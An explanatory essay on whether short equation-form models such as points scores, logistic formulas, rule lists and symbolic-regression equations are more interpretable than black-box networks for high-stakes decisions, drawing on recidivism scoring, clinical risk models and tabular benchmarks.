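# Are equation-form models more interpretable than black-box networks for high-stakes decisions?

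## The claim and the terms it uses

An equation-form model is a formula, short enough to write down, that computes a prediction from its inputs. A doctor uses one when adding up points for a patient's symptoms, as does a bank when it multiplies an applicant's debts and late payments by fixed numbers and sums the results. The usual contrast is with a large neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions, those that can seriously affect a person's life, health, liberty or livelihood, should rest on equation-form models because people can check an equation but not a large network. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) states that what ordinary networks learn "cannot be inspected, verified or extracted". FICO, the American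 credit-scoring company, trains its credit models as short statistical formulas and cites interpretability as a reason, as Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

Recent papers claim that equation-form models are more interpretable than black-box networks for high-stakes decisions in medicine, finance and defence. In *DeepPySR*, Chen, Vinsen and colleagues (2026) used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, to derive a heart-disease formula from the records of 303 patients. They write that models in such fields must be "auditable, legally defensible, and comprehensible to domain experts", and they call their formula "fully auditable" and short enough for a reference card. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) makes a similar claim for a heart-disease rule built on a graded "and", which turns two values a and b between 0 and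 1 into max(0, a + b − 1). The paper argues that any reader who knows that one definition can verify the rule step by step.

In finance the pressure often comes from regulators. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) states that in regulated domains "a model that cannot be explained cannot be deployed". It also objects that many supposedly interpretable models are formulas with dozens of inputs, which no regulator could read.

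The defence version of the claim assumes a different reader. *ARYA* (2026), a description of an AI architecture by its developers, presents a guidance system that computes flight paths and intercepts only from explicit physics, with "zero neural network parameters in the critical path", because a prediction error there could kill. Three machine-learning models advise the human operator but cannot override the physics. An engineer at a desk presumably checks these equations, since nobody works through an intercept calculation while the weapon is in flight. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*, a newsletter item from the European aerospace community, raises the same worry about pilots and black boxes but arrives at a decision tree extracted from a neural network, so distrust of networks does not necessarily lead to equations.

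### The chain of steps

Written out, the argument for equation-form models runs as follows.

1. The model is a short formula, so people can read it.
2. Because they can read it, they can predict what it will output for a given case.
3. Because they can predict it, they notice when an output is wrong.
4. Because they notice, they correct the output or the formula.
5. Because they correct it, decisions improve.

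Researchers call the ability in step 2 simulatability and the ability in step 3 error detection. Step 4 is part of human oversight, which requires people to have both the ability and the authority to correct a system. Every "because" in the list is an empirical claim, and each can be false even when the earlier steps hold. A nurse may compute a risk correctly and not know that a drug has distorted one of the inputs. A clerk may know that a score is wrong and have no power to change it. A confident correction may make the decision worse. The cases in the following sections test different steps, and success at one step is weak evidence about the next.

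Careful authors hedge even step 1. Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences*, call the equations that symbolic regression discovers human-interpretable "in principle", and *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) treats interpretability as something the method can offer but does not always guarantee. *Turning Time Series into Algebraic Equations* (2026) instead defines a model as interpretable if its outputs can be traced concisely through analytical equations. That definition makes step 1 nearly true by stipulation, and it does not require that a reader understand the equations. Whether interpretability is a property of the equation or depends on its reader remains in dispute.

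### One risk, two models

Suppose a hospital estimates the risk that a patient with a severe infection will die, using age in years and the level of lactate in the blood, a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen. The numbers are invented:

log-odds = −6 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Statisticians use log-odds because log-odds, like a weighted sum, can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. They call this kind of formula logistic. For a patient aged 70 with a lactate of 4, the log-odds are −6 + 2.8 + 2 = −1.2. Converting this to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^1.2), a risk of about 23%.

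The two multipliers are coefficients, fixed numbers that set how much each input counts, and each can be explained in a sentence. One extra unit of lactate adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5, about 1.65, whatever the patient's age. At a lactate of 5, the same patient's risk is about 33%. A doctor can also check the formula against what she already knows. If a typing error had turned +0.5 into −0.5, the formula would give patients with more lactate a lower risk, and she could spot the mistake from the minus sign before anyone used the formula.

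A small neural network with the same two inputs might have 16 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies age and lactate by its own two weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through tanh, a fixed S-shaped curve. The output is a weighted sum of the 16 results plus another constant. That makes 32 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 65 parameters. The network may well fit the data better, for instance if risk climbs steeply only when old age and high lactate coincide. But none of the 65 numbers has a meaning on its own, because reversing the signs of a hidden unit's two input weights, its constant and its output weight leaves every prediction unchanged. The doctor therefore can't use the sign of a single weight to tell whether lactate is dangerous, which was possible with the logistic formula.

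### From points scores to networks

These two models lie on a scale of complexity, with the points score at the simple end. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prominent advocate of such models, presents 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Five findings count one point each and a sixth counts two, and a table converts the total into a risk, such as 11.9% for one point, 50% for three and 88.1% for five. A machine-learning method, rather than doctors, produced the score. The risks in the table match the logistic formula log-odds = points − 3, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With the table, a user at the bedside can count points instead of calculating exponentials.

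Rudin reports that the score cut the duration of brain-wave monitoring by 63.6% per patient. This is a final outcome, and it doesn't show which earlier step produced it. A score can help because it is accurate and quick, even if no one ever catches an error in it.

Linear and logistic formulas with fractional coefficients, like the invented one, come next. A linear formula uses the weighted sum itself as the prediction, such as a price, while a logistic formula converts the sum into a probability. An additive model replaces each product of coefficient and input with a curve. For example, age might add nothing up to 50 and a great deal after 75. The reader then needs a graph for each input instead of a single coefficient, but can study each graph alone because no curve depends on another input.

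Free-form equations drop that restriction, and the search may combine inputs by any operation its designers allow. The heart-disease formula of Chen and colleagues is a good specimen. For patients whose electrocardiogram dips in a certain way after exercise, it is:

sin(2.06 × sin((sin(3.18 × slope × cp) + 0.19) × (sex × ca + 0.23 × op − 0.23 × sin(0.98 × chol) + sin(thal + 0.25))))

Here op is the depth of the dip, chol is cholesterol, and ca is the number of major blood vessels visible on an X-ray. The variables cp, slope and thal are code numbers for the type of chest pain, the shape of the electrocardiogram and a blood condition. Rounding the result to 0 or 1 gives the diagnosis. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the formula classified patients better than random forests and a neural network did. All its inputs are established risk factors, which the researchers regard as providing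 "direct clinical interpretability".

A reader can compute this formula with a pocket calculator and still be unable to justify it to a cardiologist. If cholesterol is entered in milligrams per decilitre, the usual American unit, sin(0.98 × chol) is about 0.92 at a level of 232 and about −0.82 at 235, so a medically trivial difference moves the term from near its maximum to near its minimum. And because 3.18 is close to π, the sign of sin(3.18 × slope × cp) depends on whether the product of two category codes is odd or even.

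The neural network at the far end of the scale is also a formula, but a very long one. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) points out that networks also provide analytic expressions, and that symbolic regression differs by looking for short ones. Conversely, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, propose an equation that serves as both classifier and explanation, and remark that it can be viewed as a network with exponential units. Researchers often use expression size, the number of variables, constants and operations, as a proxy for how hard a formula is to read. Size doesn't capture the problem with the heart-disease formula, which lies in what its parts mean.

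Simplifying a model can barely affect its performance or reduce it sharply. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng and colleagues fitted an equation to 395,492 loans and cut it from 42 inputs to about seven. Its performance at picking out defaulters, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.101, went from 0.886 to 0.885. Converting the short equation into a points score lowered this to 0.329. They had split each input at its median without looking for better cut-offs, so the drop reflects a crude conversion more than a defect of points scores in general. Rudin says that 2HELPS2B, which an algorithm optimised as a points score from the start, is just as accurate as black-box models.

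### Three senses of transparency

Lipton's 2016 paper separated three properties that are often all called "transparent". One is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation behind a prediction. The invented logistic formula easily meets this standard because it needs only two multiplications, two additions and one conversion. The 65-parameter network needs 48 multiplications and 16 values of tanh, which is tedious but possible. The full loan equation raises 42 inputs to 42 different fractional powers and multiplies the results, so it is hardly easier to work through than the network. Lipton had already argued that no model type is intrinsically interpretable and that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact network. How simple a model must be depends on its user,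 as *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) also argues, though human limits leave less room for disagreement.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Additive models mostly meet this condition. Decomposability also lets a reader question a model without computing anything. The short loan rule predicts default when, among other things, total interest received is high, the last payment is low and income is high. Anyone who knows lending can see from the list of inputs that the rule cannot judge a new application, because six of the seven exist only after the bank has paid out the loan. The same reader might also object to treating high income as a warning sign. But Lipton cautions that a coefficient can change sign with the choice of the other inputs, so an odd sign may be an error or may result from what else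 is in the formula. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Conventional symbolic regression uses a partly random search, so it can produce a readable formula without such a guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton's framework but uses the term differently, to mean the openness of the calculation from input to output, a standard that any published formula meets. Lipton advised that anyone claiming a model is interpretable should first define the term.

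Some studies have tested the first two senses by asking people questions about formulas. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested simulatability by asking people to pick a formula's output from several choices, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable moves within a range. In the finance study by Lumadjeng and colleagues, which had 36 respondents, between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction, for both the pruned equation and its simpler versions. Yet finance professionals chose the equation for practical use in only 14% of assessments, and AI researchers in 10%. The comprehension questions in these studies measure how well people can read an equation and predict its behavior, but do not require them to spot a wrong prediction.

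### Two meanings of "black box"

Rudin defines a black box as "a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary". These two problems need different solutions. Publishing all the weights of a neural network removes the secrecy but does not make the network easier to understand. A company can easily understand a points score that it keeps as a trade secret, but the people being scored cannot check it any more than they could check a neural network.

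When a model is too complicated to follow, developers often add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. One common technique fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. For the 70-year-old patient, the formula might show that each unit of lactate adds 0.5 to the network's log-odds. The network could behave quite differently at a lactate of 9, and the explanation would not show it. An equation-form model avoids this mismatch because its formula is the calculation itself. Rudin's objection to post-hoc methods starts from the mismatch, since an explanation that matches the model in nine cases out of ten misdescribes the tenth. Lipton accepts that post-hoc explanations can mislead, particularly when their designers tune them to please, but argues that they can also convey something useful without making the model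 less accurate, and that people explain their own decisions in much the same way.

Secrecy makes the approximation even harder. Outsiders can fit it only to the scores and case records they manage to obtain, and they may wrongly conclude that the model uses certain inputs.

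## Recidivism scores: short published rules against a secret formula

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested again after release. American courts and parole boards use it widely in decisions on bail and parole, but its formula is a trade secret. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, fitted its own linear formula to the scores. Race helped to predict the scores even after ProPublica had allowed for age and criminal history, and it accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objected in 2019, in the article that presents the seizure score, that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear approximation might then give weight to race only because race correlates with age and criminal history, whose effects it fits badly. COMPAS may not use race at all, and nobody outside the company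 can read the formula to check.

### Glenn Rodríguez's parole hearing

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was reportedly denied parole because of a data-entry error in COMPAS. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, attributes the parole board's decision to his high score. Rodríguez found that one of the inputs was wrong without seeing the formula, but he could not show how the error had affected his score because the company would not disclose how much each input counts. He went before the board again the following year with the same faulty score.

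With the coefficients, he could have recomputed the score in front of the board, though it is less clear that this would have freed him. San Quentin News reports that the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform group, examined 168 parole hearings and found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. According to Vera's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, commissioners who refused parole despite a low score often cited the original crime. Louisiana allows less discretion. ProPublica reports that a risk score there automatically bars many prisoners from parole consideration, and that one prisoner said he and others have no idea how the scores work.

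Errors like the one Rodríguez found are probably common, because COMPAS requires more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if people enter 1% of the answers wrongly, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for a rule with three inputs.

### Three rules from the same county

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present such a rule. Their algorithm, CORELS, searches for short lists of if-then statements. From records that ProPublica had collected in Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model:

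1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A rule list involves no arithmetic, but like a short equation it fits on a card and anyone can apply it by hand. CORELS chooses the list that minimises

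share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. At λ = 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long. For each unfinished list, CORELS therefore calculates the best result that any completion could achieve, and discards the list if a finished one already does better. When no unfinished lists remain, the best finished list is provably optimal for the training data and the stock of candidate conditions. That took under a minute for the Broward records. The proof does not extend to future defendants.

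On cases held back from training, CORELS was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. In 2018, Dressel and Farid fitted a linear classifier to only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, and found it about as accurate as COMPAS. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid also had 400 online participants each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and judge whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS.

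The short rules match COMPAS, but neither predicts recidivism well. The usual Broward file has 7,214 records, and between 45% and 48% of them show a new offence, depending on how researchers count. Always predicting "no arrest" would therefore be right in 52% to 55% of cases.

The list is easy to criticise, which is part of its appeal. It predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record, but not once he turns 21. It also predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with three prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with three. A defence lawyer could raise either point in court, or object to the use of sex as a factor. Someone in Rodríguez's position could show whether a miscounted offence had changed the result. But publishing the rules does not make them fair, and CORELS and COMPAS had similar gaps in error rates between racial groups. Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy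 on such models, since the rules are not causal and do not account for the harm each kind of error does.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin used this comparison in 2019 to argue against black boxes in high-stakes decisions generally. The argument starts from the claim that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its black box perfectly, because one that did would itself be an interpretable model and would make the black box unnecessary. Even an explanation that reproduces nearly every output may use different inputs from the black box, as ProPublica's formula may have done with race.

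Rudin says people tolerate these explanations because they believe that accuracy requires a black box. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, depicts accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin notes that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She finds that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of convictions.

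Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other. But readable models let the team find faults in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. This is one researcher's experience, but the same gain is plausible wherever the data are messy and experts are willing to look at the model.

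Risk scores leave out some factors, which a judge has to weigh alongside the score. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who had the formula could at least see that this factor was missing.

Rudin proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Either rule would change the market, since no company could charge much for a three-line model based on age and prior offences. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and expert time to build, and that too broad a ban might discourage companies from useful work.

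The proposal depends on what counts as "the same level of performance". It also gives the seller of a black box little reason to search hard for an interpretable alternative, so it would help to know in advance when one is likely to exist.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

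{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

where L is the error on the training data and θ is the loss of accuracy that one is prepared to accept. If the best model is wrong in 33% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong in at most 34%. These sets can be large even for simple classes. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes an experiment in which researchers generated 350 nearly optimal logistic formulas from the Broward records, using only six yes-or-no inputs.

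A geometric argument shows when a large set of good models, called a Rashomon set, must include a simple one. Each model can be treated as a point, with models that behave alike close together. If the good models fill a region large enough to contain a ball of a certain radius, and every complicated model has a simple one within that radius, then there is a simple model near the centre of the ball. That model is also good because it lies inside the ball. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls a large Rashomon set a certificate that a simpler accurate model exists, "under suitable assumptions". The argument requires a simple model near every complicated one, because otherwise a thousand good models could all be slight variations on one complicated function, with nothing simple nearby. Even when a simple model is guaranteed to exist, someone still has to find it,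 which is why algorithms such as CORELS matter.

Noise strengthens the argument for simple models. Semenova and colleagues define noise as randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot capture, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job. They reason that noise increases the variance of a model's loss. If a model errs in 10% of cases, its loss is 1 in those cases and 0 in the rest, so the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the error rate rises to 26% and the variance to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. With more variance, a model's error on the training data becomes a poorer guide to its error on new cases. Analysts see this when they test on held-back data, and they respond by choosing a simpler class of models. In experiments with decision trees on four real datasets, the best depth fell as the researchers added noise. Good models also make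 up a larger share of a simpler class, a pattern the team found in 19 datasets and proved for decision trees under certain assumptions. The geometric argument then applies again, and an even simpler model may be good enough.

This is a good explanation of why three rules could match COMPAS, but it depends on the data being limited. With enough records, training error again becomes a reliable guide to error on new cases, even when outcomes are noisy, and any advantage of a complex model can show up in the results.

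The Rashomon effect also creates a difficulty for supporters of simple models. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared ways of fitting additive models and found that equally accurate ones could contradict each other. Models that used very few inputs sometimes missed patterns and treated rare groups unfairly. If several short formulas fit the records equally well, the decision about a defendant may depend on which one the court happened to adopt, though the defendant can at least point this out if the formula is published.

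### What simplicity costs in accuracy

Rudin makes the accuracy claim more strongly in a 2025 essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, writing that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems "because they can't". She counts additive models and carefully optimised decision trees as simple. A linear formula is often too simple, since the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, but these models can follow such a curve and still fit on a page.

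Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 can test this. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, reviewed 1,053 tabular datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rank methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A standard random forest has a rating of 1,000, and a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so the leaderboard also gives an average gap. *TabPFN-3 (2026)* defines this gap as the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the given method's, averaged over all datasets.

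Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the leaderboard as it stood in autumn 2026, with 99 entries. Four of them cover the range from network to weighted sum:

| Method | Type | Elo | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
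| Linear or logistic regression | weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

Boosted trees are sums of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. An explainable boosting machine builds one curve per input in the same way, and usually adds a few tables for pairs of inputs. A pretrained tabular network first learns from many other tables, often artificial ones. It then takes the user's labelled records as examples and predicts new cases without further training. The ratings for the other three methods come from combinations of several tuned versions, and a single tuned explainable boosting machine reaches 1,220.

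By these ratings, the additive model should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to the pretrained network on about 98%. The differences in accuracy are smaller than these percentages suggest. AUC, a common measure, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the best method on a dataset had an AUC of 0.90, then at the average gaps in the table, the pretrained network would score about 0.895, LightGBM 0.879, the additive model 0.874 and the linear formula 0.849.

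The old comparison with boosted trees still favours Rudin, at least for additive models, but pretrained networks now have a consistent lead. The noise argument may not cover these networks because it concerns analysts who fit a class of models to the dataset they have. A pretrained network also uses what it learned from other data, so a small, noisy dataset limits it less. However, the leaderboard does not directly test high-stakes prediction, because Erickson and colleagues excluded tasks that raise obvious ethical concerns and the remaining datasets presumably vary a good deal in noise.

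Results from health and credit data are closer. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares methods for detecting heart disease from survey answers, with 88,413 respondents in the test set. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model, had an AUC of 0.843. CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, and the pretrained network TabICL each had an AUC of 0.844. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference below 0.005 as equivalent performance, and Rudin's proposed rule would need a threshold of this kind. TabICL took over 19 minutes to score the test set, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

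In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested boosted trees and readable models on 24 real datasets, including the Broward records, loan applications and several medical collections. LightGBM averaged an AUC of 0.909 and the explainable boosting machine 0.908. The explainable boosting machine was long, though, with an average of 2,278 table entries, compared with 3,051 end points in LightGBM's trees. A reader can inspect it curve by curve, unlike the trees, but could not copy it onto a card. Compact models with 133 to 140 components scored between 0.898 and 0.900, about 0.01 below LightGBM, and were still far longer than the three rules from CORELS.

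On three small medical datasets, with 155 to 768 patients, Krishnamoorthy's compact models beat all the others by 0.5 to 1 point. This fits the noise argument, since complex models do worse when data are scarce. The argument also fits the Broward records, which were among the hardest of the real datasets for every method.

A seller who finds one readable model inaccurate has not shown that all the others would be inaccurate too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares seven readable methods on 79 classification datasets and finds no stable ranking, although additive models and symbolic regression do best at predicting quantities. A fair search under Rudin's rule would therefore have to include several kinds of readable model.

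### Images and text

Rudin limits the claim in two ways. The 2025 essay restricts it to noisy problems, where chance affects the outcome. Image recognition involves almost no chance, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and very large networks dominate both there and in language. The 2019 article restricts the claim to inputs that are meaningful by themselves, such as the number of prior offences. The brightness of a single pixel is not, so a doctor would learn nothing from a formula made of pixels, even a short one.

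These limits do not always occur together. A hospital may want to use a scan to predict whether a patient will die within a year, which is a noisy outcome. Many models may then perform about equally well even if none of them is a short formula in the pixels. Anyone who wants to check such a model has to study the network itself or translate it into something simpler.

People sometimes catch a network's errors. Rudin cites a team led by Zech, which noticed that its network for reading chest X-rays was using the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's disease. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have made the problem impossible to miss.

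### Simple models kept secret

COMPAS is a weak example of the dangers of complexity. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it by hand, without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would apparently be interpretable if the company published it. Comparing COMPAS with CORELS therefore compares a secret model with a public one, which provides little evidence about whether equations are more interpretable than neural networks.

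Medicine has a similar case. Hundreds of hospitals have used a model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was reportedly a penalised logistic regression, a logistic formula fitted in a way that keeps the coefficients small. It would look like the invented formula for age and lactate, with more inputs. But Epic kept it proprietary, so doctors who received its alerts could not inspect the coefficients.

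Epic's sepsis model performed badly when outsiders tested it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises a study by Wong and colleagues, who measured an AUC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts concerned patients who had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several outside studies. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but still many false alarms and large differences between institutions.

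Researchers discovered these failures without the formula, by comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes. The same test works equally well on a neural network. But staff at a hospital where the model does no better than chance also need to know why it works elsewhere. To find out, they would have to see which inputs the formula uses and how much each one counts, then check whether their hospital records those inputs the same way.

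## Clinical risk equations found by symbolic regression

A hospital that wanted to replace a secret risk score with a public one would need a formula that predicts about as well, and it could search for one using symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form of the equation, such as a weighted sum of age and lactate, and fits only the coefficients. Symbolic regression searches for both the form and the coefficients.

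### How the search works

Most programs store each formula as a tree. In the tree for −6 + 0.04 × age + 0.5 × lactate, the additions are at the top, the multiplications are below them, and the constants and inputs are the leaves. The analyst decides beforehand which operations a tree may contain. Chen and colleagues' heart-disease formula could contain so many sines only because they allowed the search to use them.

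The most common search method is genetic programming. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) describes it as a cycle that starts from a population of random formulas, represented as trees. The program changes some formulas at random, for example by replacing lactate with log(lactate), and recombines others by moving a branch such as age × lactate from one formula to another. It then measures how well each new formula fits the data, drops most of the poor ones and repeats the process.

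Early symbolic regression programs drew the constants at random, so they could discard a good structure because its constants were bad. Many newer programs fit the constants to the data for each structure they try. For instance, given the form c₀ + c₁ × age + c₂ × log(lactate), the program finds the values of c₀, c₁ and c₂ that give the smallest error.

An extra term can nearly always improve a formula's fit to the training data a little, so formulas would keep growing if error were the only criterion. Many programs therefore score size as well. Suppose a search leaves four formulas with 5, 9, 15 and 31 parts, which are wrong in 30%, 24%, 26% and 23% of cases. The formula with 15 parts can be discarded, because the one with 9 parts is both shorter and more accurate. Each of the other three is the most accurate of its size or smaller, and together they form the Pareto front. Someone still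 has to choose among them, and most people would probably take the formula with 9 parts, since 22 more parts reduce the error by only one percentage point.

### Why two runs can give two equations

Even short formulas are too numerous to try one by one. With 331 candidate inputs, as in the blood-pressure study below, there are about 14 quadrillion ways to write a formula with four arithmetic operations and five inputs, not counting the choice of constants.

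Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard. No known fast method is sure to find the best equation in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a puzzle about sums. The puzzle is to decide whether you can reach a target by adding numbers from a list, using each as often as you like. With 6, 9 and 20, for example, you can reach 44 (6 + 9 + 9 + 20) but not 43. This small case is easy, but the puzzle becomes NP-hard when the list is long and the numbers are large.

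Suppose a dataset has one patient, with inputs 6, 9 and 20 and outcome 44, and the search may use only addition. A formula with zero error exists exactly when some sum of 6s, 9s and 20s equals 44, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₂ + x₃. A fast method for finding the best formula would therefore also solve this kind of number puzzle quickly. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion, that symbolic regression is NP-hard, through a problem about networks.

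The proof concerns the hardest cases, so a search may still do well on a particular set of patient records. Some programs guarantee the best formula, but only within a restricted family, as CORELS does for rule lists. The rest search partly at random and stop at a time limit, so two runs on the same records can return different equations, and neither is necessarily the best. A doctor therefore can't assume that the form of such an equation reflects how the disease works.

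### Treatment-resistant hypertension

La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, looked for patients whose blood pressure stays high despite taking several drugs for it. Up to 20% of these patients may have primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormone disorder that doctors often miss, and guidelines recommend testing them for it. A clinician read the charts of 1,200 primary-care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system to decide which had treatment-resistant high blood pressure, and a second physician reviewed unclear cases.

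Their program, FEAT, could use only comparisons and the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", and it fed the results into a logistic formula. Because its output depends on the random starting point, they ran it ten times. They discarded the models that scored in the lowest quarter on validation data and kept the smallest of the rest, a procedure they themselves call "ad hoc". The chosen formula adds six terms to a constant to get the log-odds of resistant hypertension:

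| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood-pressure drugs | +1.33 |
| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | +0.95 |
| Variation in the yearly number of visits while on two such drugs | −0.52 |
| Typically 1.25 or more visits a year while on four or more such drugs | +0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | +0.42 |
| Highest blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | +0.40 |

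The third term uses a standard deviation, and the others are yes-or-no conditions. A patient with several visits on three drugs and an average pressure of 135 gains 1.33 + 0.95 = 2.28 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds almost tenfold. These two terms match how doctors define the condition.

La Cava and colleagues were surprised by the calcium term, so they went back to the data and found that high calcium was more common in patients who had taken thiazides, a class of blood-pressure drug that can raise it. An overactive parathyroid gland, which also raises calcium, is associated with high blood pressure too. They suspect that the term identifies a few patients whom rules about drugs and blood pressure would miss. This shows how a short formula can help its developers notice and investigate an odd term. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and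 the term may work less well at a hospital that prescribes different drugs.

The term for variation in visits is harder to defend. Few doctors could calculate its value without querying a database, and a patient might reasonably ask why irregular visits should lower the score.

FEAT's formula also wrongly flagged some patients who already had heart failure or chronic kidney disease. The chart reviewers excluded these patients, but none of the formula's six terms covers either illness. A specialist who knew the definition could predict this error from the formula and add the exclusion by hand. A larger logistic model with 130 inputs did lower such patients' scores, but its developers would have had a harder time seeing why.

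#### Accuracy against black boxes

La Cava and colleagues compared the formula with a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees, on 300 patients held back for testing. Their measure was the share of flagged patients who have the condition, averaged over all possible cut-offs. A perfect model scores 1, and flagging patients at random would score about 0.24. The formula, which had 11 parts, scored 0.78, and the random forest, which had 119,760, scored 0.90.

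The team calls the loss of accuracy small, citing earlier tests within the training data in which the formula scored 0.69 and the forest 0.75. The gap of 0.12 on the test patients is harder to call small, although only 73 of them had the condition and the margins of error barely overlap. On two easier tasks, recognising ordinary hypertension and recognising hypertension with unexplained low potassium, the formulas scored within 0.01 of the forest.

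At the cut-off the team chose for primary care, the formula found 62% of patients with resistant hypertension, and about 70% of the patients it flagged had the condition. If a fifth of true cases have the hormone disorder, about one in seven flagged patients would have that disorder. That may be good enough for a cheap screening test, and a doctor could reasonably prefer the formula to the random forest. The case for the formula would be weaker if a missed patient faced immediate danger.

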